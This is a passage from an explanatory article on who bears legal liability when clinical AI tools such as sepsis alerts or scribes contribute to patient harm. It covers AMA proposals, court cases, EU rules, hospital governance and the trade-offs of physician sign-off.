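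The October framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, under which a hospital promises to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues. Suppose a jury awards a family $2 million and finds the vendor 70% responsible and the hospital 30%. The vendor would pay $1.4 million and the hospital $600,000 without the clause, but the clause makes the hospital pay the full $2 million, so the company that could fix the model has less reason to do so.

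AI agents can carry out a task, such as renewing a prescription, without a person approving each step. The AMA published separate guidance on them earlier in October. Bruce (2026) describes the guidance in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* and says four questions guide the AMA's approach to liability and licensing. Requiring AI agents to earn authority through evidence resembles how hospitals give junior doctors more independence as they show that they can work safely.

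The AMA has an interest in a liability shield because it would benefit most of its members. More than 80% of physicians now use AI at work, up from 38% in 2023, according to Pennic's *AMA Survey* (2026). The AMA also insists that AI can't replace doctors, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Margaret Lozovatsky, a senior AMA executive, says in Justice's *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (2025) that "clinical decision-making must still lie with clinicians". Together, these positions would leave physicians with the final say and less of the liability for it. This is defensible when the physician couldn't have known that the data were wrong, but much less so when the physician could have examined the patient.

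### Where hospitals and developers stand

Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), told Tanner that hospitals and the leading AI companies are in a "standoff" over who will control AI agents and answer for them. In most states, he said, the health care provider is currently liable. Hospitals also worry that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' data.

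Hospitals and vendors each have to monitor something that the other can't. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the tools perform, because hospitals can't see inside many of them. That reason is only partly convincing, because the University of Michigan couldn't see inside Epic's sepsis model but still found from its own patients' records that the model missed two cases in three. A vendor can't easily tell whether a ward's nurses answer the alerts.

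Developers prefer to leave the final responsibility with users. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece by a physician, quotes a typical disclaimer: "User assumes full responsibility for all clinical decisions." AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, has asked the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. The group opposes monitoring duties that add work regardless of a product's risk, according to Bettelheim.

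Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has bought malpractice insurance, and Anderson said the state was considering shared liability. This one policy suggests that an insurer can price the risk, though it doesn't show that the larger developers will accept the same terms.

### What US courts ask

In a malpractice case, the family must prove that the physician had a duty to the patient, failed to act as a reasonable physician would have in the same situation, and caused harm as a result. Law360 reports a lawyer's view that it isn't central to the case whether a physician chose the wrong treatment because they trusted a machine too much or for some other reason.

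Few courts have ruled on AI itself, so Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, drew on cases about older software. They advise hospitals to weigh the risk of each tool separately. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from a company that insures nurses, uses much the same approach, based on how likely an error is, whether someone could catch it in time, how much harm it could do, and how easily an injured patient could win compensation. For example, a clinician can wait a few hours to correct an AI scribe's draft, but a physician may have only minutes to judge a sepsis alert.

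A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, including nurses. It can also be liable for its own negligence, for example if it chooses unsuitable equipment, maintains it badly or has no safe procedure for using it. Claims about the hospital's own negligence matter more where regulators don't check a tool before hospitals use it. Gerke (2025), in *Liability risks of ambient clinical workflows with artificial intelligence*, points out that current AI transcription tools aren't regulated medical devices in the US, so responsibility for their safety falls on others.

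Developers have had mixed results in court. In an Alabama case over a death after heart screening, the software developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. But in *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim against a maker of electronic records. Staff thought they had ordered continuous monitoring for a patient after surgery, but the software had scheduled it differently, and he suffered severe brain damage. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are increasingly holding AI companies responsible. Anderson's description still seems to fit hospitals better, though Hilbert may be right in general.

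The insurance requirement is essential to the AMA's proposed shield, because patients could be worse off if legislators passed the shield without it. If the law protected the physician and a licence like Alabama's protected the developer, the family might be able to sue only the hospital, or perhaps nobody if the hospital had done nothing wrong.

### Rules written for decision tools

US civil rights law bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 federal rule applied this ban to tools that support decisions about patients, including AI and simple scoring charts. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. The AMA's *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* objects that the rule creates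 new liability for physicians. Many physicians can't test a model for bias, so the objection has some merit for a small practice, but much less for a large hospital.

The duty to search also has a gap, because a tool can underestimate the needs of Black patients without using race, for example by using past spending as a stand-in for illness. The general ban would still apply, but a hospital that only checked its tools' inputs would miss the problem.

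The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, joined CHAI in issuing guidance on AI in September 2025. It covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, checks for bias, staff training and confidential reporting of safety problems. The guidance is voluntary, and so is the certification the two organisations planned to build on it.

Voluntary guidance can matter in court because it helps define what a reasonable hospital does. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, a physician could cite such guidance to argue that the hospital is responsible. Although the guidance is meant to help hospitals, it might strengthen the case against those that can't comply, such as a small hospital with no data scientists.

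The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk AI to follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they find a serious risk, they must stop using the system and tell the developer. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties now start later than hospitals expected, on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

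None of these rules determines who pays when a particular patient dies. A separate EU directive helps with that question by treating software as a product, so a patient harmed by a defect doesn't have to prove that the developer was negligent. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

### A correct alert that a physician overrides

Suppose the night nurse from the first example phones the physician on call about the 70-year-old woman. This time, the physician attributes her fast pulse to pain, dismisses the alert and asks for another check in four hours. The woman has sepsis and dies the next day.

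The physician is the most exposed to liability. Suppose that, as in Michigan, only 12% of flagged patients have sepsis. About seven in eight alerts are then false, but if the physician dismisses a correct one and the patient is harmed, a lawyer can show the jury that one alert. Law360 raises the prospect of a physician having to testify that they ignored multiple alerts. The physician's best defence is a good reason for dismissing the alert, based on an examination of the patient and written down at the time. The fact that most alerts are wrong is a poor reason if the patient's blood pressure had also fallen.

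The nurse reported the alert, but if she was still worried and the hospital's escalation protocol required her to call a second physician, a lawyer would ask why she didn't. If there was no such protocol, the lawyer would ask the hospital why no second physician was called. The family could also ask why the hospital kept using a tool that was wrong seven times out of eight, and whether it had enough staff that night. The developer probably faces little legal risk, since its model was right in this case.

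The family must also prove that the delay caused her death, usually on the balance of probabilities. Suppose 30% of patients like her die with prompt treatment and 40% die with late treatment. The probability that the delay killed her is then

(40% − 30%) ÷ 40% = 25%

This is below 50%, so the claim could fail even if the physician was clearly careless. Some states instead allow compensation for a lost chance of survival. A hospital that relied on lawsuits to find its failures would miss many of them.

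The most useful records show what each person knew at the time. They include the score, the data behind it, the model version, what appeared on the nurse's screen, the time of the call and the physician's reason for dismissing the alert. The committee's minutes would show whether managers knew about the false alarms. Families often have two years or more to sue, so the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short.

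Recording reasons for overrides need not take long. If a hospital had about 19 false alerts a day, as Michigan did, and each explanation took one minute, its physicians would spend a combined 20 minutes or so a day on them.

### A false alert that a physician follows

Now suppose the woman has internal bleeding rather than sepsis. Both can cause a fast pulse and low blood pressure. The physician accepts the alert and orders antibiotics. Nobody looks for bleeding until the morning, and she dies.

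| | What they might have done wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Physician | Accepted the alert without examining her or considering other causes |
| Nurse | Reported the alert but not other signs, such as blood in a surgical drain |
| Hospital | Skipped local validation, let the data run late or made treatment compulsory after an alert |
| Developer | Failed to disclose that the model confuses bleeding with sepsis, or released a faulty update |

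Following the software doesn't excuse the physician if a reasonable colleague would have checked for bleeding. But more of the blame could now fall on the hospital and the developer. The family would want the developer's test results, the hospital's local validation, any earlier reports of the same mistake and the contract. They would also want to know how old the blood count was when the model used it. If the laboratory link was three hours behind, the model may have worked correctly but on out-of-date data.

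Proving that the model was defective could be hard and expensive, because the family would need experts to show what was wrong with it. For some devices that the FDA has fully approved, federal law also blocks many state-law claims.

The AMA's shield would apply mainly to this second case, because in the first the AI product didn't injure anyone. A physician who followed an alert might therefore have legal protection, while one who overrode it would not. This difference could lead some physicians to give antibiotics to patients who probably don't need them.

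The phrase "as intended" could also undo the protection. If the developer instructs physicians to verify every alert, it can argue that a physician who followed a false one didn't use the tool as intended. A law would have to define how much checking is enough, perhaps by requiring only what a physician could reasonably do with the information and time available.

### The moral crumple zone

The physician in these cases may become what Elish, the anthropologist who studied Sepsis Watch, calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that people who work with automated systems can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the machine's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the blame went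 to pilots who had suddenly had to take over from the autopilot.

The term fits the second case well if the physician had ten other patients, an outdated blood count and a hospital rule to treat within an hour, but it fits the first badly if a physician with time to spare refused to get out of bed. A good test is what the person could have seen and changed before the harm. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) describes physicians as in a "no-win" position, accountable for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand. Nurses could be in a worse position, because at Duke they had to pass on the alerts but had no authority to act on them.

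A hospital can reduce the problem by giving staff the authority and time to do what it holds them responsible for.

### Existing board committees or a new one

The hospital's board sits above the clinicians and the governance committee, and must hold managers to account. Intermountain Health, a large health system based in Utah, assigned AI to its board's existing committees instead of setting up a separate one. According to Justice, the AMA advises health systems to decide first who will be accountable for oversight, and then whether AI fits their existing structure or needs new committees.

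The advantage of Intermountain's approach is that the people who oversee an area of work also oversee the AI in it. A board quality committee that already reviews sepsis deaths can ask whether the AI's alerts helped. A separate AI committee might see that the alerts were accurate without learning that the ward had too few nurses to answer them.

An AI scribe affects privacy, billing and the quality of records, so three committees could each assume that another had examined it. A separate committee can keep one list of all the AI tools and build expertise that existing committees may lack.

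No study seems to have compared patient outcomes under the two arrangements. A large hospital could reasonably compromise by keeping a specialist committee of managers to approve and monitor tools, as CommonSpirit does, and having it report to whichever board committee oversees the work each tool affects. A small hospital might do better with its existing committees, because the same few people would probably sit on a new one.

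### Finding errors after launch

There is little evidence on whether this oversight works after launch, and the interviews by Owens and colleagues were not encouraging. Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn* quotes Derek Angus, a physician who spoke about a recent expert summit on AI: "the tools that are most adopted have been least evaluated". This may be because hospitals quickly adopt tools that seem low-risk, such as scribes, and see less need to test them.

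ECRI, a US non-profit organisation that works on patient safety, set up a scheme in 2026 for reporting errors that involve AI. There is a strong case for pooling reports because one hospital may never see enough errors to recognise a pattern. If a faulty update caused one serious error a year in each of 100 hospitals, each error would look like an isolated mistake to the hospital where it happened, but a shared database could receive up to 100 similar reports a year.

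The database would probably receive far fewer than 100 reports. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' own reporting systems captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. At that rate, the database would receive about 14 reports, which might still be enough to reveal the fault. AI errors may be even harder to capture, because staff must first realise that AI was involved. A nurse who finds a wrong diagnosis in a patient's record may not know that an AI scribe put it there.

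Voluntary reports can't show which tool is safest. A tool with 50 reports may be more dangerous than one with five, or it may just be more widely used in hospitals with careful staff. The reports are more useful as a warning that a hospital should check its own records for the same problem.

Fear of lawsuits discourages reporting. Hospitals take less legal risk when they report to a federally listed patient safety organisation, because US law generally keeps those reports confidential and out of malpractice cases. The family can still obtain the original medical records.

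### When compulsory sign-off makes decisions worse

Most of these rules and proposals assume that a clinician should approve the AI's recommendations. But a clinician who is less accurate than the AI may replace its right answers with wrong ones.

Microsoft's October 2026 study in *Science* makes this a serious objection. Its AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the AI was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

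Those figures don't show what would happen if physicians had to sign off the AI's answers. Suppose it is right in 80 of 100 cases. Write r for the share of its wrong answers that physicians correct, and s for the share of its right answers that they spoil:

right answers after sign-off = 80 × (1 − s) + 20 × r

If an AI tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, physician sign-off improves accuracy only if the share of wrong answers that physicians correct is more than four times the share of right answers they wrongly change. If they correct 30% of the wrong answers and wrongly change 5% of the right ones, the number of correct answers rises to 82. If they still correct 30% but wrongly change 10%, it falls to 78. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the share corrected would have to be more than 19 times the share wrongly changed.

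Physicians could well fall short of that, since the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave too little weight to an accurate AI. They therefore risk replacing the AI's correct answers with wrong ones, and this risk grows as the AI improves.

However, simulated cases probably overstate the advantage the AI would have on a ward. They give the AI and the physician facts already written down, while a real patient may be confused, leave out a symptom or look much sicker than you would expect from the numbers. The journal's cases are also deliberately unusual, and a hospital could call in a specialist for many of them. Above all, diagnosis is only part of the work. The physician must also decide whether to treat a frail patient, and a simulated patient can't refuse an operation or get worse while waiting for a scan.

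Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. If a physician changes three correct diagnoses of minor infections to wrong ones but stops one fatal overdose, sign-off has lowered accuracy but probably done more good than harm. This is a good reason to require sign-off before dangerous or irreversible treatment, but a weak reason to have a physician approve every low-risk result, especially when the AI is confident and the physician has no additional information.

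A hospital could measure r and s for its own staff by recording the AI's answer, the physician's final decision and the diagnosis that later proved correct. If sign-off spoiled more answers than it corrected, the hospital could limit it to cases where the AI's confidence was low or the stakes were high. No physician would decide the remaining cases, so the hospital and the developer would have to agree beforehand which of them would answer to the patient.
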